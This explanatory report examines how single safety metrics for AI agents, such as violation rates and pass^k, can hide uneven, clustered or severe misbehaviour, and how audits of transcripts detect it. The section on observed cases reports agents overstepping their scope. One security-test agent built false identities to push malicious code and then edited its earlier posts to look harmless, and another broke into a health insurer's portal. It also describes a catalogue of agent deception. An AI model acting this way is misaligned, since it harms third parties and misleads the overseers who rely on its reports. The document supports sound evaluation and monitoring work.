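# Whether aggregate safety metrics hide divergent behaviour in deployed AI agents, and how audits detect it

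## What does a safety rate count, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work on a task, for example by running code, changing a database or sending messages. Companies that build or deploy agents often describe an agent's safety with an aggregate metric, a single number that summarises many attempts, such as the share of attempts in which the agent broke a rule or its average score on a set of tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that test scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. But an agent that behaves much the same in every case can get the same score as one that behaves well in most cases and badly in a few. Telling them apart requires an audit, in which someone examines the individual cases.

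### A refund agent and its records

For example, an online shop might use an AI agent to handle customer complaints. A written policy lets the agent refund up to $100 on its own, but only for orders less than 30 days old. Larger refunds need staff approval. One run is the agent's work on one complaint, from the first instruction until the agent stops. Each run includes several actions, such as looking up the order, checking the delivery date, issuing a refund, and writing to the customer.

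The shop's computers keep a log of what the agent received, did and produced. The part of the log that covers a single run is called a transcript. A transcript typically holds the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the results the tools returned, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, in which the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes its practice. Anyone judging the run also needs the refund policy in force that day, because it determines whether a $150 refund was a breach. Staff cannot read every transcript, so the shop uses a monitor, an automated system (usually another AI model) that reads transcripts and flags suspect ones.

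A configuration is the model together with its instructions, tools and permissions. If the shop raises the limit to $500, it has a new configuration, even though the model is the same.

Developers test agents of this kind before release. One widely used test is *τ-bench* (2024). An AI model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a company's policy while it works in a database of orders or flight bookings. The agent passes a task if it leaves the database in the one correct state and its replies include the required information.

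### The choices inside a violation rate

A violation rate is the share of runs in which an agent broke a stated rule or limit. Computing it requires deciding what counts as a violation, what to divide by, who or what detects violations, and which period the rate covers.

A safety rate depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay out $400 and the payment system rejects the transfer. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) counts such attempts. The team ran 19 models three times each on 41 office tasks in a simulated company, built on a product that imitates business software, and a gateway blocked and recorded every change the models attempted. Sometimes a model attempted a change and announced it in the same turn, before it could know that the gateway had blocked it. The team did not count this as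 a false claim, but they did count announcing an action the model had never attempted. The rulings made at this stage reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%, although its behaviour had not changed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests coding agents, also counts it as overstepping when an agent acts on the right target with too broad a command, even if it did what the user wanted.

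The choice of denominator, the number one divides by, can change the rate much more. In a hypothetical month, the shop's agent handled 10,000 runs for 4,000 customers and took 80,000 actions. It broke the refund policy in 100 of those runs, sometimes more than once, for a total of 120 forbidden actions. The 100 runs involved 80 customers and fell on 27 of the month's 30 days. Customers asked for a refund in only 2,000 of the 10,000 runs, and all the violations happened in those 2,000.

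| Divided by | With a violation | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 120 | 80,000 | 0.15% |
| Runs | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Runs with a refund request | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Customers | 80 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Days | 27 | 30 | 90% |

All five rates are correct. A manager who wants to know how often the agent goes wrong when it has the chance needs the 5%, while the 2% is more useful to a customer who wants to know her own odds over the month. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, makes the same distinction. It divides violations by the number of events that could have led to one, so a robot does not look safe merely because few such events occurred.

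Published figures also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. These figures concern distress among a chatbot's users, not violations by an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) relies partly on a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls, because the company could not reliably link its business customers' calls into whole sessions. Deployments that need many calls therefore weigh more in the results than deployments that need few. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting both the outcomes of whole runs and the violations at individual steps.

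A safety rate can also leave out runs in which the agent does nothing. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 simulated economic decisions, such as setting a wage or sizing a trade. It divided violations by the number of actions the models carried out, so decisions on which a model took no action are left out of the rate and reported separately. Sadon and colleagues likewise leave out runs without a usable answer, and concede that this favours a model that refuses to start a hard task. An agent can also finish its runs without breaking a rule and still achieve little. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates in Sadon and colleagues' test, 23%, but did the task correctly in only 30 of 122 answered runs.

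A safety rate also depends on how violations are detected. Code can check rules that reduce to a number, such as a $100 limit on refunds, but other rules need judgement. Ling and colleagues used numeric thresholds where they could and an AI judge for matters of wording, such as whether the agent played down a risk. On a sample also labelled by people, the judge agreed with them in 89.1% of decisions overall but in only 77.1% of those about understatement, where it tended to miss violations. In the office test, code flagged suspect runs and a person read every flagged one. This removed false alarms, but any violation that matched none of the code's patterns went uncounted. Monitors can both miss violations and flag acceptable behaviour, and small differences in detection matter a great deal when events are rare, as OpenAI notes of its own figures.

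Over a longer measurement period, each customer has more runs, so more customers will encounter at least one violation even if the rate per run stays the same. Agents' behaviour can also change over time. In a second experiment, Ling and colleagues had agents with lasting memory work through 30 successive periods while their performance targets rose. Some agents that had complied at first began to break rules, which a rate measured only in the early periods would not have shown.

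### Five ways behaviour can diverge behind one rate

Once those choices are fixed, the safety rate is still an average over cases, which can differ across repeated runs of one task, kinds of task, models or configurations, and the people affected. Violations can also differ in how much harm they do.

Language models produce their output partly at random, so the refund agent may correctly refuse a complaint nine times and pay it out on the tenth. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks has the same average as one that fails at random equally often. They measure consistency by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs, and averaging the result over all tasks. An agent that always passes half of its tasks and always fails the other half scores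 1, while one that passes every task half of the time scores 0. Both succeed in 50% of their runs, but only the first agent's owner can avoid the failures by not giving it certain tasks.

In the office test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both violated in 22% of their answered runs, but mostly on different kinds of task. On refunds and order support, Opus violated in 12 of 18 runs and Astra in none. On tasks with confidential fields or misleading documents, Opus violated in 3 of 36 runs and Astra in 12 of 36. These samples are small (18 runs are three attempts at six tasks), but a shop choosing a refund agent would want to see the results. In the economic test, GLM-5 had the lowest overall rate of the eight models, 8.5%, but the highest rate on privacy, 41.7%. Models can also follow a rule under one kind of pressure and break it under another. None of the eight exceeded a portfolio agent's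 position limit when a user openly asked them to, but two exceeded it in more than 90% of their actions when they had only a return target to meet.

A company that runs several models or configurations may report one pooled rate for all of them. The pooled rate in the office test was 40%, while single models ranged from 22% to 55%. Models with equal scores can also behave differently with customers. Kirgis and colleagues examined transcripts from the airline part of τ-bench, where the usual score is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all five attempts. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about the same. But when simulated customers pressed for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

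An agent can also serve some people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real people bring τ-bench's retail tasks to an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with participants from the United States. It succeeded in 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The study measured task success rather than rule-breaking, but failing to give a customer a refund they are owed is also a harm. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which used simulated users, found that for agents operating a computer, the kind of user affected the score about as much as the choice of model did. Some gaps may not be real, and the differences between countries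 in *Lost in Simulation* could have been due to chance. For this reason, *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents treat demographic groups differently in hiring, lending and medical triage, compares each gap with the variation between repeated runs.

A safety rate that records only whether each run had a violation leaves out severity. The refund agent that pays $101 and the one that pays $5,000 have each committed one violation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives a similar example for robots. Under a force limit of 200 newtons, contacts of 201 and 500 newtons count the same, so the benchmark adds an index of how far each run exceeded the limit. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0), multiply the average weight by the share of runs with a violation, and subtract the product from 1. This improves on a bare count, but a single score can still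 hide differences in severity. An agent with minor violations in 40% of its runs and an agent with grave ones in 10% both score 0.9. The team also keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging can hide a rare catastrophe.

### Accuracy, description and the audit

A safety rate can be wrong, or it can be right overall but describe hardly anyone's case. If the shop's monitor found 100 violating runs and missed another 100, the true rate is 2% rather than 1%, even if every customer ran the same risk. If the count of 100 is correct but 90 of the violations occurred in 300 runs about returned electronics, those customers faced a rate of 30% and everyone else faced about 0.1%.

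Kirgis and colleagues found that the score on an airline test was inaccurate and also left out uneven behaviour. Half of the 50 tasks had errors in the database, the expected answers or the instructions to the simulated customer. When the team excluded these tasks, the average score across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Even the corrected score did not show that one model readily gave way to pushy customers. Better detection and grading can correct an inaccurate rate, but finding uneven behaviour requires breaking down the rate or reading the cases.

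An audit here means that someone examines individual cases instead of relying on the reported figure alone. The auditor may be an employee in another department, a customer's engineer or a public body. The AI Security Institute audited its own tests by examining 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. A pass rate does not distinguish those attempts from failures caused by a lack of skill.

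### Deployment, internal use and tests

The conclusions a safety rate can support depend on where the runs took place. Agents deployed to customers handle real orders and money, in whatever mix of cases the customers bring. Developers also use agents internally, on their own code and systems. Anthropic reports, for instance, that its coding agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, but that finding covers only one company's workforce. Agents under test face cases that somebody selected, often because they are hard. OpenAI warns that the error rates from its tests do not represent ordinary traffic, because it picks examples that are likely to draw a bad response. Similarly, the 22% rate for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra comes from tasks that each contain a trap, so it does not estimate how often either model misbehaves in an ordinary office.

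Usage data does not always show whether an agent's action was real or a test. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its customers' traffic were real, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. In the same traffic, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic cautions that such averages can obscure the deployments with the most risk and autonomy.

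## How can a low average rate hide very uneven behaviour?

Suppose the online shop's agent handles 100 types of task, such as late deliveries, lost parcels and returned electronics, and completes 1,000 runs of each. It breaks a rule in 1,000 of these 100,000 runs, so its violation rate is 1%. This rate does not show how the violations are spread across the task types. In world A, the agent breaks a rule in 10 of the 1,000 runs of each type. In world B, it breaks a rule in all 1,000 runs about returned electronics and in no other run.

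### Repeating the same task

An auditor who picks a task type at random and watches one run has a 1% chance of seeing a violation in either world. Watching five runs, each of a separately chosen type, does not help her tell the worlds apart, because the chance of seeing at least one violation is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, in both.

The results differ only if she picks one type and watches five runs of it. The chance of at least one violation is still 4.9% in world A, because every run carries its own 1% risk, but it is 1% in world B, because she sees a violation only if she picked returned electronics. The chance that all five runs contain a violation is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, in world A, but still 1% in world B, since the agent gets every electronics case wrong. The expected number of violations is 0.05 in both worlds.

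In world B, the shop can eliminate violations by handing electronics returns to its staff, but in world A it has to improve the agent or add checks to all its work. Real agents usually fall between the two, though some come close to world B. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents in simulated office software. In the best setup, the agent passed 22 of 44 tasks in at least 60% of attempts, never passed 16, and fell in between on the other six.

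### Splitting the variance

Variance is the usual measure of how much outcomes differ from their average. If a run with a violation counts as 1 and a run without one as 0, the variance of a randomly chosen run is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall violation rate. At a rate of 1%, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, no matter how the violations are spread across task types.

The law of total variance splits the total into two parts. The within-type part is the variation among repeated runs of the same type, calculated by averaging *p*(1 − *p*) across types, where *p* is each type's own rate. The between-type part is the variance of the types' rates around the overall rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses this split to distinguish an agent's randomness from differences between its tasks. In world A, all the variance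 is within types because every type has the same rate, while in world B it is all between types because repeated runs of one type always end the same way.

The intraclass correlation is the between-type variance divided by the total variance. It is 0 in world A and 1 in world B. The table adds a third case, in which ten task types have a violation rate of 10% each and the other 90 have no violations.

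| | World A | Ten types at 10% | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall violation rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At least one violation in five runs of one type | 4.9% | 4.1% | 1% |
| Five violations in five runs of one type | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| Within-type variance | 0.0099 | 0.0090 | 0 |
| Between-type variance | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |

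When violations are rare, the intraclass correlation can be low even when the agent behaves unevenly. In the middle column, ten types have ten times the average rate and the other 90 have no violations, yet the correlation is only 0.09. Even in the bad types, nine runs in ten have no violation, so most of the variance lies within types. An auditor therefore also needs the rate for each type.

Researchers who test agents usually treat a high intraclass correlation as a good sign. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) compare two evaluations in which an agent answered 73% of questions correctly, one with a correlation of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. They regard the agent with 0.66 as more dependable because its result on a question was more likely to repeat. They also ran the older model GPT-4o, with web search, 64 times on each of the hardest questions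 in GAIA, a test for general assistants. It was right 6.6% of the time with a correlation of 0.30, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between repeated attempts at the same question. When the outcome is a violation, a high correlation still means the agent is predictable, but it also means the same cases repeatedly go wrong, which is bad for the customers who have them.

The result also depends on how the auditor groups the runs. If the shop in world B groups its runs by weekday, and electronics returns make up 1% of the work every day, each weekday has a rate of 1% and the correlation is 0. Grouping can also raise the correlation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the correlation to measure differences between agent configurations, and calculates it separately for each task. Pooling the tasks would count differences between easy and hard tasks as differences between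 configurations.

Chance also makes the types' observed rates differ. In world A, if every run independently carries a 1% risk, most types will have between 4 and 16 violations in 1,000 runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* corrects the between-group part for this noise before it calculates the correlation.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agent tests often report two measures based on repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of the same task succeeds. It suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code that must pass a set of tests. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. *τ-bench* introduced it for work such as customer service, where the agent must handle the same request correctly every time.

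If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. An auditor does not know *p*, but she may have *n* runs of the task, of which *c* succeeded. She can then estimate the two measures as follows, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

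For example, suppose eight of ten runs succeeded. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any five runs must therefore include a success.

Raising the observed success rate to the power *k*, which here gives 0.8⁵, or 33%, is a shortcut that overestimates pass^k on average, as Milletarì and Kundu explain. When luck makes the observed rate too high, its fifth power rises by more than it falls when luck makes the rate equally too low. However, the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than *k* successes. For that reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, reports the shortcut and acknowledges its bias.

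The formulas also assume that the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds when nothing left by earlier attempts can affect later ones. If the refund agent pays a customer in its first run and the payment stays in the database, it has a different task in its second run.

Both measures have to be calculated for each task before averaging. Here, a run succeeds if it has no violation. In world A, every type has a pass^5 of 0.99⁵, so the average is 95.1%, while pass@5 is almost exactly 100%. In world B, pass^5 is 100% for 99 types and 0% for returned electronics, so the average is 99%, and pass@5 is also 99%. Raising the overall success rate of 99% to the fifth power would instead give 95.1% for both worlds.

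World B therefore has the better pass^5, even though the agent mishandles every electronics return. More generally, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when the chance of success varies, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power *k*. It recommends investigating large gaps between the two figures before treating repeated runs as independent. An agent can have a high pass^k and still fail every time at one kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got 31% of the tasks in one category right on all three attempts, but never solved any of the 18 tasks in another.

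### When the mix of work changes

An overall rate also depends on how often each kind of run occurs. Suppose the refund agent can only look up orders and issue small refunds in routine runs, but has administrator rights in privileged runs. The shop compares two quarters with 100,000 runs each.

| | Runs, first quarter | Violations | Rate | Runs, second quarter | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
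| Routine | 90,000 | 450 | 0.5% | 97,000 | 582 | 0.6% |
| Privileged | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 3,000 | 180 | 6% |
| All runs | 100,000 | 950 | 0.95% | 100,000 | 762 | 0.76% |

The violation rate rose by a fifth in both privileged and unprivileged runs, yet the overall rate fell by a fifth. It fell because privileged runs, which are ten times as likely to involve a violation, shrank from 10% to 3% of all runs. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives a medical example in which treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among men and less often among women.

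To remove the effect of the change in mix, the shop can apply the new rates to the old mix. If privileged runs had stayed at 10%, the second quarter's rate would have been 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 6%, or 1.14%. The agent's behaviour therefore raised the rate by 0.19 percentage points, while the change in mix lowered it by 0.38.

The shop had 188 fewer violations, and if it withdrew administrator rights on purpose, it deserves credit for a safety measure that worked. But the 0.76% figure does not show that the agent itself became safer. If privileged work returns to its old share, the shop will have more violations than it started with.

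*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be fairer in one respect made it less fair in others. The pooled results showed no such side effect. But separating ambiguous situations from clear ones showed that the models had become significantly less fair in ambiguous situations regarding physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

The mix of tasks can also decide which model looks better. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that in 29.5% of the pairs of language models it compared, one model did better on science questions and the other did better on questions about art and sports. A test with more science questions would therefore favour different models from one with more art questions.

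Even with a fixed mix of tasks, an average can improve while some tasks get worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on the 507 business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five areas of business, by between 4 and 15 percentage points, but the observed success rate fell on 126 tasks, a quarter of them. Many of these declines were small enough to be due to chance, so the count overstates how many tasks really got worse. Still, no one could tell from the five averages which tasks to check.

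### How much harm each violation does

Two agents can commit violations at the same rate and on the same tasks but cause very different losses. Suppose two agents each commit 1,000 violations in 100,000 runs, a rate of 1%. The first agent's violations are all wrong refunds that cost the shop $20 each. The second agent makes 999 such refunds and once deletes the shop's order database, which costs the shop $500,000.

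The expected loss per run is the probability of each kind of violation multiplied by its cost, summed over all kinds. It is $0.20 for the agent that makes only wrong refunds and about $5.20 for the agent that deletes the database. The severity weights that Rabanser and colleagues use follow the same classical definition of risk, with a severity score instead of a dollar cost.

Expected loss is more informative than the violation rate, but it is still an average. An agent that makes 1,000 wrong refunds of $520 each also costs about $5.20 per run. The shop would notice the wrong refunds within a day and could stop the agent after losing a few thousand dollars. A deleted database costs half a million dollars before anyone can react, which could put a small shop out of business.

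Rare disasters are also easy to miss in testing. If the agent deletes the database in one run out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including a deletion. In the other 90% of such tests, the agent would appear to cost $0.20 per run. Rabanser and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator sets a separate target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Airlines cannot make up for missing that target by having few ordinary faults.

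### Failures that occur together

Violations can also cluster in time. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 runs a day. If each run independently has a 1% risk of a wrong refund, about ten occur each day, and staff who can correct 50 a day keep up. Suppose instead that each day has a 1% chance of a faulty update that makes every run that day issue a wrong refund. The long-run rate is still 1%, but one bad day produces 1,000 wrong refunds, which take the staff 20 days to correct.

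Errors that occur in the same cases can also undermine safeguards. Suppose the shop has a second agent check every refund, and each agent makes the wrong decision in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 in 10,000 cases. If both are copies of the same model and misread the same sentence of the policy, they could be wrong in the same cases, and the check would catch nothing. The shop can't tell from the two 1% error rates which situation it is in.

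Tests can contain clusters too. *AgentS4D* (2026) built 328 safety cases from 76 original tasks. Cases from the same task are not independent, so the paper treated each original task as one unit when calculating the uncertainty of its results.

### When an average is enough

For some decisions, the average is enough. If every wrong refund costs $20, the shop loses $20,000 over 100,000 runs in both world A and world B, so a manager who only has to budget for refunds doesn't need a breakdown by task type. An average is enough when the cases are interchangeable for the decision, the harms are independent and add up, and the mix of work is stable.

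Whether cases are interchangeable depends on what people know and can do. A customer who has not yet bought anything and is equally likely to end up with any type of complaint faces a 1% risk in both worlds. Once she has a broken laptop to return, her risk is 1% in world A and 100% in world B. In world B, the average would still be enough for the manager's budget, but it would mislead the customer about her own risk.

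Harms add up when two violations do twice the damage of one. The harms from wrong $20 refunds add up this way, at least until there are enough to threaten the business. The harms from deleting a database and then its only backup do not, because the second deletion makes a repairable loss permanent.

When runs are not independent, the average rate still gives the right expected total, but the actual total can be far from it. Over 100 days with 1,000 runs a day, the shop expects 1,000 violations. If the runs are independent, the total will very probably be between 900 and 1,100. If violations come only from the faulty updates described above, the shop has a 37% chance of no violations, a 37% chance of exactly 1,000 and a 26% chance of 2,000 or more.

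An average rate from one period predicts the rate in another only if the mix of tasks stays similar. The same applies when a developer tests an agent on one set of tasks and a customer uses it on another. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly language models performed across the subject areas of 19 tests, then removed questions from overrepresented areas. The overall scores shifted substantially on tests where performance was uneven. They changed little where it was even, so a reader could rely on those scores without knowing the exact mix of questions.

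A single average can also be estimated more reliably than a separate rate for each task type. If 10,000 runs are split evenly among 100 task types, each type gets only 100 runs, and at a violation rate of 1% many types would have one violation or none purely by chance. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, testing as many tasks as possible with few repetitions gives the most precise estimate of the average. But a test that runs each task only once cannot show how outcomes vary across repeated attempts.

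The average cannot show whether these conditions hold, since it is 1% in both world A and world B. The shop has to break down the rate at least once before relying on it. It should do so again after changing the model, the agent's permissions or its own product range, because each of these changes can alter the rates for particular tasks or the mix of work.

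## Has this been observed in AI agents?

Researchers have found averages that hide uneven behaviour in controlled tests, where they can repeat tasks and compare models on the same work. The evidence from agents in ordinary use, whether inside AI companies or with customers, consists mostly of individual incidents and rarely includes how many runs had no problems.

### Customer service at a simulated airline

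The most detailed evidence comes from the airline part of τ-bench, where Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. They first looked for tasks where fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded and more capable models did relatively worse. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the transcripts alongside the instructions and expected answers, and the researchers checked each task themselves. In nine of the faulty tasks, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. One of these required a cancellation that the policy prohibited, so an agent that followed the rules failed. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had faults in the database or the grading.

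Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the 13 models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%, so the original 20.8% was far from the average on either half of the test. Some of the rise was inevitable, because the team had used low success rates to find suspect tasks, and removing tasks that almost every agent fails raises the average. But researchers at Amazon had separately flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, including 20 of these 25, so the evidence of errors does not depend on that method alone. The two teams disagreed about nine tasks, so the exact number of faulty ones remains uncertain.

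The evidence of uneven behaviour comes from the 25 sound tasks, 13 of which instructed the simulated customer to push for something the policy did not allow. An AI judge counted a violation only if the agent gave way after the customer had pressed it, and ignored unrelated rule-breaking. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo gave way about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar.

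The fourfold difference is less certain than the errors in the tasks. It covers only 13 situations, however many times each model attempted them. It also depends on the AI judge, and the team compared its judges with human reviewers only in the search for faulty tasks. In that search, the reviewers found that about a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged were sound, as were about a quarter of those Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. If a judge wrongly faults one model more often than the other, the ratio between them will be wrong. The comparison is good evidence that one score can hide two very different ways of treating a pushy customer, but both models are old, so it does not show how much today's models differ.

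### The same task, five times

Rabanser and colleagues included newer models, testing 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of the 26 airline tasks that the Amazon researchers had not flagged and each of 165 tasks from GAIA, the test for general assistants. Where the provider allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's output, which left only incidental sources of variation, such as rounding differences in calculations.

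The results still varied from run to run. All the models had low consistency scores, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both tests. The scoring is strict, since an agent that passes a task four times out of five scores only 0.36. But using five runs per task inflates the scores. An agent that passed at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because it would sometimes pass or fail all five runs by luck.

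Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The team suggests that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a task. The team also had GPT-4o reword each task's instructions in five ways without changing their meaning. Some models did noticeably worse on the reworded versions, even though most handled deliberate tool failures well. Two customers who want the same thing but phrase it differently could therefore get different results.

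The findings on safety were more encouraging. An AI judge checked the airline transcripts against four rules, including verifying the customer's identity and charging the correct amount. The most recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The consistency scores cover only task completion, so they can't be used to tell whether the remaining violations occur on the same tasks each time. The study also used only two tests, with one set of prompts and tools for each.

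### Unsanctioned actions in a security test

Models can differ much more when they have more freedom to act. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models try to break into simulated computer networks, for example to find a protected piece of data. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs covered in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

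In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

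Overall, 8% of the runs included an unsanctioned action. AISI also gives the number of runs for Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and states that both of Sol's unsanctioned actions occurred in a single run. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
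| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The 8% figure is therefore far too low for Mythos 5 and too high for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the 21% for Mythos 5 is an average over very different runs. The model took no unsanctioned actions in 34 of its 43 runs, and those it did take came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent.

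These percentages do not measure how likely each model is to misbehave in general. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often than the other models, the prompt could explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the correct instructions. The five other models had fewer than nine runs each on average, which is too few to show that any of them is safe. AISI also tested the models in configurations that customers could not buy.

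AISI discovered the behaviour when its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity had begun, rather than through the test's results. It then reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert reading. A count of solved challenges would not have distinguished an agent that stayed inside the simulated network from one that tried to deceive real people.

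### Incidents outside planned comparisons

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had listed 44 incidents as of June 2026. It scored each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

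Only some of these incidents happened in real use. METR took 18 from its own tests of what models can do, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (its reports on new models) and three from a post by OpenAI. METR believes most of these 24 occurred in real use. The catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

We cannot calculate violation rates from these numbers because we do not know how many runs are behind each count. Thirteen incidents involve Anthropic's Mythos Preview and only one involves its Opus 4.6, but this does not show that Mythos Preview oversteps more often. Anthropic may have described more incidents in one system card than in the other. Companies that publish nothing contribute no incidents to the catalogue, however their agents behave. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions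 that involved cheating, but it listed only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they did not notice or report.

In another case, from June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found that the Medicare server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients'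 records.

This agent was not a customer's, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company was evaluating an unreleased model at the time. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August, when it searched its past runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It told the Australian government in September.

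The search covered billions of evaluation and training runs. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The search was continuing, and the number of runs involved could be much larger than the number of organisations, but even 1,000 such runs would be less than one in a million. That rate would look excellent in a safety report, even though the incidents included a break-in at a national health insurer. A more informative rate would count only runs in which an agent had internet access and its task called for non-public data.

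### Cases without rates, and rates without cases

Published monitoring figures often include the number of runs checked, which incident catalogues lack, but don't describe individual cases. OpenAI, for example, uses an AI model to read its internal coding agents' sessions after they end, and people review the ones it flags as suspicious (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). After five months, the monitor had read tens of millions of runs. It had raised no alerts at the highest level of severity and about 1,000 at a moderate level, many of them caused by OpenAI's own deliberate tests (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*).

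That is less than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, but an alert is not necessarily a violation, and the monitor may have missed some violations. The totals also do not show whether the alerts came from all kinds of coding work or mostly from one kind, such as work by agents that could change live systems. A manager deciding which agents should lose a permission would need to know this.

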